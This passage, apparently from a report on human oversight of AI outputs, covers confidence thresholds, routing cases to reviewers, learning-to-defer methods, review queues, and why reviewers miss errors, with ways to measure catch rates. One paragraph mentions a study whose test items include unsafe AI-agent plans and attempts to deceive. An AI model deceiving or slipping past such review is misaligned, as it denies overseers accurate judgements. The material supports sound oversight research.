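The method doesn't need calibrated scores. If the scores are poor at separating correct outputs from incorrect ones, the threshold comes out higher and more outputs go to reviewers. But the 1% is a share of all outputs, so if the system releases only a fifth of them, up to 5% of the released ones could be wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) describes methods that limit errors among the released outputs instead.

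The guarantee also holds only on average, so a particular set of labelled cases can produce a threshold that lets through more than 1%. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee for a fixed batch of cases. Experts label the cases where the AI is unsure, and the method keeps the share of wrong labels in the whole batch below a chosen limit with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The method treats the experts' labels as correct, so the limit doesn't cover their mistakes.

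An average can also hide differences between kinds of cases. Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues point out in *ReCIRC* (2026) that a single threshold often overprotects easy cases and underprotects hard ones. If a hospital calibrated one threshold on all its draft replies, replies about parking could account for very little of the 1% and replies about chest pain for far too much. Separate thresholds would solve this, but each needs its own labelled cases.

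Stricter error limits take more cases to verify. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates that showing an error rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 2,995 independent cases without an error. Invoices from the same supplier don't count as independent, because the same layout may cause the same mistake in all of them. If an organisation relaxes its threshold after seeing the results, the guarantee no longer holds, so it should confirm the new threshold on cases it didn't use to choose that threshold.

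All these methods assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. If BLS had calibrated a threshold on injury reports from 2019, its guarantee would not have applied to the COVID reports of 2020. Less visible changes matter too, such as a software update or a disease becoming more common. For medical software at a new site, *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses separate groups of local labelled cases to estimate how common the condition is, set the threshold, and test it.

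### Google DeepMind's test with human raters

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether routing by confidence improves AI oversight. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable judgements that agreed with the majority. Unlike GPT-4.1's agreement in Ding's test, this score was fairly well calibrated.

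The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences. The human raters, recruited online and not chosen for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The human raters did better than the AI only where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

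The researchers then gave raters nine forms of AI help with the difficult sentences. Only one significantly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. It showed the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict too, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. A majority vote of raters who had seen only the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

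The evidence no longer made a significant difference in a later round, when the raters had more practice and their individual accuracy without help was 82.7%. In that round, showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made raters less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

The main weakness is that Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. A threshold chosen for doing best on one set of cases will usually do less well on the next. A follow-up with the same lead researcher, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), avoided this by setting thresholds on one set of questions and testing them on another. The study used 416 human raters and 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and attempts to deceive.

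Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of items and the human majority on 62.5%, but they made different mistakes, so a router that always chose the correct answer when either had it would have reached 78.0%. The routers that Shi and colleagues tried gained nothing on average. Even with the best rule for each combination of data and method, they averaged 0.3 points below using only the human answers or only the AI answers, whichever was more accurate. Rescaling the confidence scores improved their overall calibration but did not necessarily make them better at identifying errors. AI help again made raters less accurate on items that the AI got wrong. Raters without help were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet missed, while raters who saw its three best answers were right on 20.6%.

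The follow-up used tasks on which AI models do poorly, so routing may work better on ordinary business tasks. But its test was stricter. An organisation should expect no gain from routing by confidence until it has measured one on its own cases.

### Errors made with high confidence

Even in the successful DeepMind test, people did not review most of the AI's errors. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, and about 111 of those were among the 280 that people rated. The other 125 or so, about 53%, had confidence scores above the threshold.

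This can happen even when confident outputs are rarely wrong, because there are usually so many of them. On one set of comparisons, the judge in *JEV-as-a-Judge* was wrong in only 2.1% of its most confident decisions, but those errors made up 21% of all its errors. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a system made about 1,425 errors in 5,000 cases. Sending 27.7% of the cases to review still left about 564 of those errors (40%) among the accepted answers.

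Raising the threshold catches more errors only if they score below the new threshold, and a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026), two AI judges matched merchant records, and 367 cases went to review. In another 46 cases, both judges wrongly found no match, so the system accepted their answer. Two more models would between them have got 22 of these right, but all four models missed the other 24. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's and Gemini's errors overlapped more with each other than with people's errors, so a human check adds more than a check by another model, provided the case reaches a person.

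To find errors that a model makes with high confidence, an organisation needs checks that ignore the confidence score. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the example of software that reads a payroll payment of 480,000 as money coming in. The digits are right, so the model may be very confident, but the account's running balance no longer adds up. Software can detect this with a simple calculation and send the statement to a reviewer whatever its score. Such checks find only the kinds of error that somebody anticipated, so the organisation also has to review a random sample of released outputs to look for others.

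## Matching each output to a reviewer who can judge it

Review only helps if the reviewer can tell whether the output is right, and the hospital's scheduling clerks could not judge the blood-thinner instruction. Routing therefore requires choosing a reviewer as well as a threshold for review, and the best reviewer for a case is often busy with another one.

### Queues, pools and escalation

Organisations usually sort cases into queues, each with a pool of reviewers who may take cases from it. Some limits on who can join a pool are absolute. In California only a licensed clinician may refuse care on medical grounds, and someone who can't read Finnish can't check a letter in Finnish. Within those limits, the organisation divides the work by subject, such as cardiology or tenancy law.

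Google Cloud's *Human-in-the-Loop Overview* describes a service, since discontinued, that sent data extracted from documents, such as invoice amounts, to a customer's own staff or a partner's for review. Managers could set up pools of reviewers, assign tasks and compare reviewers' efficiency, while confidence thresholds limited how many documents reached the pools. The overview is still online, but Google Cloud set 16 January 2025 as the service's last day and refers customers to certified partners. Efficiency figures need careful use in any replacement, because a manager who assigns work by speed may favour the reviewer who looks least closely.

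Large online platforms do similar matching on a much bigger scale, and language is an important criterion. Their moderators judge users' posts rather than AI outputs, but the staffing problem is the same. The European Commission says the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation teams at least every six months, including the moderators' qualifications and languages. The first reports in a common format were due in late February 2026, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

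INACH, a network of groups that work against online hate, compared earlier reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found very limited capacity in less widely spoken languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators at six platforms with estimates of how much content appears in each language. It found that the smaller platforms had no moderators for the national languages of millions of EU users, and that Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. Better routing can't help when a platform has no moderator for a post's language.

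Even in a well-staffed pool, some reviewers will get cases they can't settle, and they need a senior colleague who can take those cases. Escalation depends on the reviewer noticing the difficulty, so it misses cases a reviewer gets wrong with confidence. Escalating must also carry little penalty for the reviewer. If escalated cases count against someone's speed figures, that person will start deciding doubtful cases alone.

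A second reader can catch mistakes that the first reader had no doubts about. In an invented example, two people judge the same yes-or-no cases without seeing each other's answers. Each is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 18% of cases, which go to an adjudicator who is right 95% of the time. The error rate falls from 10% with one reader to 1.9%, with an average of 2.18 readings per case. The remaining errors are the 1% of cases where both readers make the same mistake and the 0.9% where the adjudicator is wrong.

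Independence between the readers matters a great deal. If half of each reader's mistakes fall on the same cases, both readers are wrong on 5% of all cases. They agree on those cases, so the adjudicator never sees them, and the error rate is then 5.5%. Two readers who trained in the same department may well share blind spots, so it makes sense to pair people with different backgrounds.

### Estimating how good each reviewer is

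A licence shows that someone reached a minimum standard, perhaps decades ago, so it doesn't help an organisation choose between two licensed cardiologists. To compare them, the organisation can mix test cases with known answers into their ordinary work, or check each one's answers against a reference panel's.

Both methods need more cases than one might expect. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and another 80%, and each gets 20 test cases. The weaker reviewer has about a one in four chance of scoring at least as well as the stronger one. To detect a difference of that size reliably, each would need about 200 cases. Splitting the results by subject makes the comparison even less reliable, since 20 cases across five specialities leave only four for each.

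When many reviewers are compared, some can stand out by luck. If ten reviewers are each right 85% of the time, there is roughly an 85% chance that at least one of them scores 19 or 20 out of 20. A router that treated this score as the reviewer's true accuracy would send that person the hardest cases.

One remedy is to pull each score towards the group's average. If the average is 85%, for example, the organisation can add 40 imaginary cases to each reviewer's record and count 34 of them as right. A reviewer who got 19 out of 20 real cases right then scores 53 out of 60, or 88%, and one who got 15 right scores 49 out of 60, or 82%. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate. How many to add depends on how much reviewers truly differ, which the organisation has to estimate from its own records.

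Agreement with a panel can also mislead because the panel can be wrong. Suppose the panel is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases. A reviewer who is right on 95%, with mistakes independent of the panel's, agrees with it only 86% of the time. A reviewer who has picked up the panel's habits might agree 98% of the time but can't be right on more than 92% of cases. Ranking the two by agreement would put the less accurate reviewer first.

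Reviewers should be scored against later facts when those facts settle the question, as a biopsy can settle what a scan showed. Often no such facts exist. Two competent doctors can disagree about whether a borderline finding deserves treatment, and a majority vote only shows which view is more common on the panel. In such cases, someone with the authority to set policy should choose a standard, so that reviewers can at least be compared on whether they follow it. The organisation should also record who disagreed, because a case that splits a panel three to two is a poor test of anyone's skill.

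### Dividing the work when the best reviewer is busy

Even with good estimates, giving each case to the most accurate reviewer fails when one person is best at everything. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 200 cases arrive, half cardiac and half other, and two reviewers can each take 100.

| | Cardiac cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A is right on | 95% | 90% |
| Reviewer B is right on | 70% | 85% |
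| Difference | 25 points | 5 points |

Suppose reviewers A and B split 200 cases evenly, and 100 of the cases are cardiac. A is better at both cardiac and other cases but can't take all 200. If A takes the cardiac cases, A gets 95 right and B gets 85 of the others right, for a total of 180. If A takes the other cases instead, A gets 90 right and B gets 70, for a total of 160. A random split gives about 170.

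A should take the cardiac cases because A's lead over B is larger there, and this would hold even if A were better at the other cases. Suppose A were right on 90% of cardiac cases and 95% of the others, while B were right on 65% and 90%. With 100 cases of each kind, assigning the cardiac ones to A and the others to B would give 90 + 90 = 180 right answers, compared with 95 + 65 = 160 if they swapped. When errors differ in seriousness, the organisation should multiply the difference between the reviewers on each kind of case by the harm of an error there. In the original example, A should switch to the other cases only if an error there does more than five times as much harm as a cardiac one.

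Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) prove a general form of this rule in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*. With two reviewers, the best policy ranks cases by how much more accurate the first reviewer is expected to be than the second, then gives the first reviewer as many cases from the top as capacity allows. With more reviewers, the policy subtracts from each one's expected accuracy an amount that reflects how scarce that reviewer's time is, and picks the reviewer with the highest result. In the example, subtracting 15 points from A's expected accuracy gives the right assignment. A gets the cardiac cases, with a score of 80 against B's 70, and B gets the others, with 85 against A's 75.

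Reviewers' accuracies are unknown at the start, so Wu and colleagues also tested methods that learn them during the work and make a reviewer less likely to be chosen whenever that reviewer gets more than the planned share. These methods made fewer errors than random assignment. In one test, two image classifiers, each trained on one hospital's data, served as the reviewers for cases from a third hospital. With the work split evenly, the error rate was about 23%. A router fitted in advance to all the test answers, with no limit on capacity, had an error rate of 16%. The comparison favors that router, but it gives a rough idea of how much having to learn accuracies during the work can raise the error rate.

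### Training a system to choose the reviewer

A manager can match two kinds of case to two reviewers by hand. With thirty reviewers and hundreds of kinds of case, learning to defer becomes an attractive option. This method trains a system to either answer a new case itself or choose a reviewer for it. The training data contain a description of each past case, the right answer, and the answers the reviewers gave.

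Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) set out the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

Loss if the system answers = 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right

Loss if the system defers to a reviewer = the cost of that reviewer

The simplest loss is 1 when the reviewer is wrong and 0 when right. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for each consultation. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of error on a case, reviewer A has 5%, reviewer B has 15%, and the penalty is 0.1. The expected losses are 0.20 for the system, 0.15 for A and 0.25 for B, so the case goes to A. If the penalty doubles, A's expected loss rises to 0.25 and the system keeps the case.

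This loss jumps between values, but ordinary training methods need a loss that changes smoothly, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute. Much of the theory in the field is about whether a system that does well on the substitute also does well on the real loss.

In one-stage training, the system learns to answer and to defer together, so it can learn to leave cases to people when they handle them better. In two-stage training, the answering model stays fixed and only the router learns. An organisation that buys its model from a supplier will usually have to use two-stage training because it can't retrain the model.

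Collecting the data to train a system that matches outputs to reviewers takes a lot of reviewers' time. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) note in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that standard methods use every expert's answer to every training case, although some variants need fewer. With eight reviewers, 5,000 cases and six minutes per review, collecting every answer would take 4,000 hours.

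Adding reviewers to the pool can make the whole system less accurate, even though the best of eight reviewers is at least as good on any case as the best of the first two. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found this in *When More Experts Hurt*, using standard one-stage training on two datasets with answers from human experts. As the number of experts rose from two to eight, the system's error rate rose from 15.2% to 16.7% on the MiceBone dataset and from 1.3% to 3.4% on the Chaoyang dataset. On MiceBone, the share of cases that the system passed to people also rose, from 39% to 56%, which would increase the cost of review.

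The system scores possible answers and reviewers on a single scale, so each reviewer who got a training case right counts as one more correct choice and shrinks the true answer's share of the total. Suppose the most likely answer has a 60% chance of being right and the next has 20%. With one reviewer who is right 80% of the time, training divides these figures by 1.8, giving 33% and 11%. With eight such reviewers, it divides them by 7.4, giving 8% and 3%. The gap between the two answers falls from 40 points to about 5, which makes it harder for the model to learn which one is right. This failure to learn the pattern in the training data is called underfitting.

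Liu and colleagues' remedy is to credit only one reviewer per training case, the one the system currently rates highest among those who were right. With this remedy and the same type of loss, the error rate on MiceBone fell from 15.2% to 13.4% as the pool grew from two reviewers to eight. On Chaoyang it still rose, from 1.2% to 2.0%, so an organisation should test whether a larger pool helps rather than assume it does.

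Two-stage training has a different weakness. Cortes and colleagues found that a router tends to favour the expert who is best on most cases and to underuse specialists. In one experiment, they built three experts to cover 70%, 20% and 10% of an image collection. The standard router sent the third expert 0.04% of the images. Their method, which requires more confidence to pick the dominant expert, sent the third expert about 10%, and the error rate fell from 34.9% to 33.7%.

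The gain in accuracy was small, but the share of cases sent to each reviewer is still worth watching because it can show routing problems that the overall error rate doesn't. For example, a hospital's software might almost never send cases to the pharmacist who specialises in children's doses. The overall error rate could still look good, because children are a small part of the total.

Reviewers also change over time as they learn new subjects, get tired or go on leave. Dang and colleagues simulated this with three artificial experts who sorted news stories into four topics. Each expert knew two topics and guessed on the others, and their knowledge and availability changed during the test. The first expert, for example, knew topics 1 and 2 at the start and topics 3 and 4 at the end. The only feedback the system received was whether the answer it had used was right, but the experts it consulted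 were still usually right.

To notice such changes, the system sometimes chose at random among all its options, including its own possible answers. It did so for about 10% of stories by the 10,000th story and 3% by the 100,000th. This method should not be used to check whether a pharmacist has improved at reviewing dose advice, because a randomly chosen answer could harm a patient. Test cases with known answers provide the same information without that risk, though they take up reviewers' time.

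### Waiting times and the backlog

So far a reviewer's capacity has been a fixed number of cases. But cases arrive unevenly, so queues form even when reviewers have enough hours in total. For one reviewer who takes cases in order, the standard formula is:

Average wait = average review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the fraction of working time the reviewer spends on cases. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely. For reviews that take six minutes on average, it gives these waits:

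| Busy share | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes |
| 90% | 54 minutes |
| 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 99% | 9 hours 54 minutes |

Waits grow so steeply because a nearly full schedule leaves little idle time to clear a sudden burst of cases. The hospital's dose advice needs 40 hours of review a week. One pharmacist working a 40-hour week would have no idle time, so the backlog would keep growing. With two pharmacists sharing the queue, the average wait would be about two minutes.

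This creates a conflict between good matching and short waits. If two reviewers are each busy 90% of the time and share one queue, the average wait is 26 minutes. If each has their own speciality and queue, the average wait is 54 minutes, because one may sit idle while cases pile up for the other. A sensible compromise is to let the second-best reviewer take a case after a set time, but only if the difference in accuracy is small. In the earlier example, moving one of A's cardiac cases to B lowers the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points, so that case should normally wait for A.

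Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the backlog in the decision about whether to review an answer at all. Their rule adds a waiting cost to the earlier comparison between the price of a review and the harm it prevents:

Review if chance of error × cost of an error > review cost + cost of the extra waiting

The extra waiting includes the delay to later cases and grows as the queue gets longer. The main simulations assign a penalty of 1 to an error, 0.25 to a review and 0.03 per round to each waiting question. One question arrives each round, but reviewers finish a question in only 35% of rounds. When no other questions are waiting, an answer needs more than a 31% chance of being wrong to be worth reviewing. If four questions are waiting and no more will arrive, the formula raises that threshold to 65%.

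At the start, the system has no estimate of how often answers at each confidence level are wrong. It can estimate this only from the questions it sends to reviewers, and each result arrives after the question has waited its turn. The method that Saketos and colleagues propose therefore treats a confidence level as unreliable until enough reviews show otherwise. If it used the plain average instead, a few answers that were right by luck could lead it to stop sending questions at that level for review, and it would never get the reviews that could correct the error.

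The tests covered school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions, using small Qwen models from Alibaba. A model's confidence was the share of its 20 answers to the same question that agreed. On the medical questions, this was a weak sign of correctness. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A policy that relied on these scores led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning method. On the mathematics questions, the scores were more informative, and relying on them worked about as well as the basic learning method over the length of the test.

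If the threshold for human review changes with the backlog, a patient's protection depends partly on when the request came in. That may be acceptable for draft replies about parking, but dose advice has to wait for a pharmacist however long the queue is. If the wait is too long, the hospital needs more pharmacists or less AI-generated advice.

### Experts in benchmarks and reviewers at work

The results on trained routing come mostly from experts who are simulated, or who are themselves models.

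| Study | Who the experts were | How the system learned the right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mostly models and simulated people, with human answers in some tests | Immediately after each case |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated specialists and human experts' answers | From a labelled training set |
| Cortes and colleagues | Fixed models | From a labelled training set |
| Dang and colleagues | Simulated specialists who changed over time | Only whether the chosen answer was right |
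| Saketos and colleagues | Simulated reviewers who never made mistakes | Only for reviewed cases, after a wait |

Even the tests with human answers used recorded ones, which stay the same however many hard cases come before them. In practice, a reviewer who receives only hard cases may tire, and one who never sees a cardiac case will get no better at judging them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled tests may understate the complexity of real work, and they suggest trials in real workflows for future research.

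Shi and colleagues' routers drew on judgements from hundreds of people but gained nothing on average. They chose between people and a model rather than picking a specialist from a pool, so the result doesn't settle whether matching cases to specialists works. For now, queues sorted by licence, language and speciality are easier to defend than a trained router, because an auditor can check them and a manager can explain them.

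An organisation can test a trained router by randomly assigning half its cases to the router and half to the existing queues. Experts who don't know which half a case came from then check a sample of the reviewed outputs from each. If the existing queues leave errors in 10% of outputs, reliably detecting a fall to 8% takes about 3,200 checked cases in each half. The hospital has 150 refusals of cover a week, so collecting enough cases for both halves would take about 43 weeks, and far longer for a single speciality.

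## Why reviewers miss errors, and what helps them catch more

Even when a wrong output reaches a qualified reviewer, the reviewer may approve it. Research on radiologists, baggage screeners and doctors suggests four reasons: reviewers follow the machine's answer, they see too few errors to stay alert to them, they have too little time, and they get out of practice at doing the work themselves.

### Following the machine's answer

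Automation bias is easiest to measure when an experimenter controls the machine's mistakes. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, and showed them a suggested rating for each. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the readers would come to trust the system, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

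The readers believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those from systems doctors actually use, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that experts can be swayed, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, examined false alarms on brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3%. Very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, which is too few to conclude that experience gives full protection.

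Reviewers can also miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Doctors make similar mistakes with text. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in Medical Economics, describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five physicians noticed. For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 65% of the physicians missed the error, and 35% to 45% sent the draft without any edits. One physician caught all four errors, yet 75% said afterwards that they believed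 the drafts were safe to use. The simulation doesn't show whether AI drafts make replies worse overall, because physicians also make mistakes when they write their own.

Telling reviewers to distrust the model wouldn't solve the problem, because the model is sometimes better than they are. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, by now an old model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little, but reviewers who overrule such a model more often could easily introduce more errors than they remove.

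### Errors that seldom appear

People are more likely to miss something if they rarely see it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported this effect in the laboratory in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, and warned about searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. Many experiments have since found the same effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that miss rates have risen from 10% to 30–40% or more when researchers made the target rarer and changed nothing else.

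Experts at work also seem to miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, a change too small for anyone to notice. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one test session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the test.

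The two settings differed in the share of cancers, but the radiologists also knew that the second was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because people should try harder for patients they believe are real. An experiment in a working clinic couldn't change only the share of cancers, because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

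Reviewers are also more likely to miss a particular kind of error when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-search game in which players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A pharmacist who catches common dosing mistakes may therefore still miss one that comes up once a year.

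People may miss rare targets because they expect to find none, and so search less thoroughly or demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Their attention may also drift, a possibility that *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) investigated with 60 volunteers. Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rarity made people more cautious about reporting a target, but only when they learned after each answer whether they had been right. After a long run of confirmed "nothing wrong" answers, people apparently come to expect more of them.

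This matters for any organisation whose model is improving, because reviewers will see fewer errors and may catch a smaller share of them. The total number of missed errors can still fall. At the miss rates Evans and colleagues found, reviewers would miss 60 errors in 1,000 outputs if half the outputs were wrong, but three if 1% were wrong. The total rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. To use invented numbers, if the error rate halved from 2% to 1% while the miss rate rose from 15% to 35%, missed errors would go up from 3 to 3.5 per 1,000 outputs.

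The more common mistake is probably to keep using an old catch rate. Suppose an organisation measured a catch rate of 88% in a test where errors were common, and applied it to daily work, where reviewers catch 70%. It would expect 1.2 missed errors per 1,000 outputs, but the actual number would be three.

Good routing should counter the effect by raising the share of errors among the outputs a reviewer sees. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that when AI sorts scans by risk, the higher share of cancers in a reader's list may unknowingly change how readily the reader flags one. Full review keeps the share of errors low. If the hospital's clinicians read all 2,000 draft replies a week and only 20 contain errors, they read 99 sound drafts for every faulty one.

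### From images to text

Most research on finding rare targets uses pictures, in which the target is either there or not. Someone checking text has to compare its claims with a record and notice what the author left out. *For the record*, a review of software that turns conversations with patients into clinical notes, notes that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

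The evidence for automation bias applies fairly well to text outputs. The patient-message simulation used text, and so did another trial in Sánchez's review, in which wrong suggestions from a language model made physicians reason less accurately.

It is less certain that the findings on rare errors in images apply to text. In the patient-message simulation, errors weren't rare, with four of 18 drafts (22%) faulty, yet the physicians missed most of them. *For the record* is more encouraging, reporting that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have caught more there because errors were so common, but garbled speech is also easier to spot than plausible bad advice.

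Caruso and colleagues explain that when one category becomes rare, people who sort examples without feedback sometimes begin to include borderline cases in it, which is the opposite of what searchers do. A reviewer of text who seldom sees a real error might therefore start to "correct" harmless wording. An organisation has to measure both missed errors and needless corrections to tell which way its own reviewers have shifted.

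Reviewers do catch some invented facts in text. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. Six other drafts omitted something, but the physicians' own handwritten notes left out the same item 58% of the time, so some of those omissions may not have mattered.

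### Too little time

Even skilled reviewers miss errors when they have too little time. Suppose the hospital's health plan refuses 600 requests a week instead of 150 but still gives doctors 50 hours to review them. The time for each refusal falls from 20 minutes to five. A 3,000-word file takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the doctors can't read a file that long in full, even if they sign off on the refusal.

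*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that reviewers who must approve every decision start rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets make it rational for an individual official to accept the machine's answer, because the burden of questioning it outweighs the apparent benefit. A similar problem affects people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps and ask for permission along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention.

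Short review times are a useful warning sign. If the median review takes less time than reading the material would, at least half of the reviews can't have been complete. A long review doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a reviewer can spend 20 minutes on a file and still accept a wrong answer.

### Getting out of practice

Reviewers need to know what a right answer looks like, and they may lose that knowledge if they always see the AI's answer first. The most direct evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors had begun to use AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues, whose 2025 study Sánchez reviews, looked at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4%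 of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards.

The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss. Sánchez's search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

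In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of doctors' unaided skill for a gain that large, as long as the software is working. The loss matters when the software fails or misses something, because the hospital then relies on the doctor to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues sum up the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automatic system can do, the less practice its operators get for the rare occasions when they have to take over. New staff may be worse off than experts, since they might never learn to do the work unaided.

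### How to measure a catch rate

Many organisations track the override rate, the share of reviewed outputs that a reviewer changes or rejects. A low rate is ambiguous, as these invented figures show.

| | Good model, attentive reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 18% |
| Outputs overridden | 18 | 18 |
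| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Errors missed | 2 | 82 |

A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are vigilant, since people also make changes to suit their taste. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of words changed in AI-written notes ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Errors alone are unlikely to explain so wide a range.

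To measure the catch rate, an organisation needs errors that it knows about and the reviewer doesn't. The method Evans and colleagues used for mammograms can be adapted to other outputs:

1. Collect wrong outputs of the kind the reviewers normally see, and have experts confirm the errors.
2. Replace names and other details that could give them away.
3. Add them to the ordinary queue, slowly enough that errors stay about as rare as before.
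4. Block each planted output from taking effect, whatever the reviewer decides.
5. Divide the number of planted errors that reviewers catch by the number planted.

The radiologists caught 35 of 50 cancers, or 70%, but with 50 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. Estimating the rate to within about five points would require about 320 planted errors. If the hospital added ten a week to its 2,000 draft replies, reaching 320 would take 32 weeks, so comparing individual clinicians would take years.

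Planted errors also cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. To look for other kinds, a second expert can recheck a random sample of the outputs that reviewers approved. Suppose reviewers correct 60 real errors in 2,000 drafts and approve the other 1,940. The expert rechecks a fifth of those, 388, and finds eight errors, which suggests that reviewers missed about 40. Their catch rate is then 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 60%. Because this estimate is based on only eight errors, the true rate could be from about 43% to 78%, and if the expert misses errors too, these figures are too high.

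Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the data to judge staff. Using the data this way would also spoil the measurement, since reviewers under threat have a reason to hunt for planted cases or flag everything. It's better to report catch rates for a whole team and use them to plan workloads, breaks and training.

### What raises the catch rate

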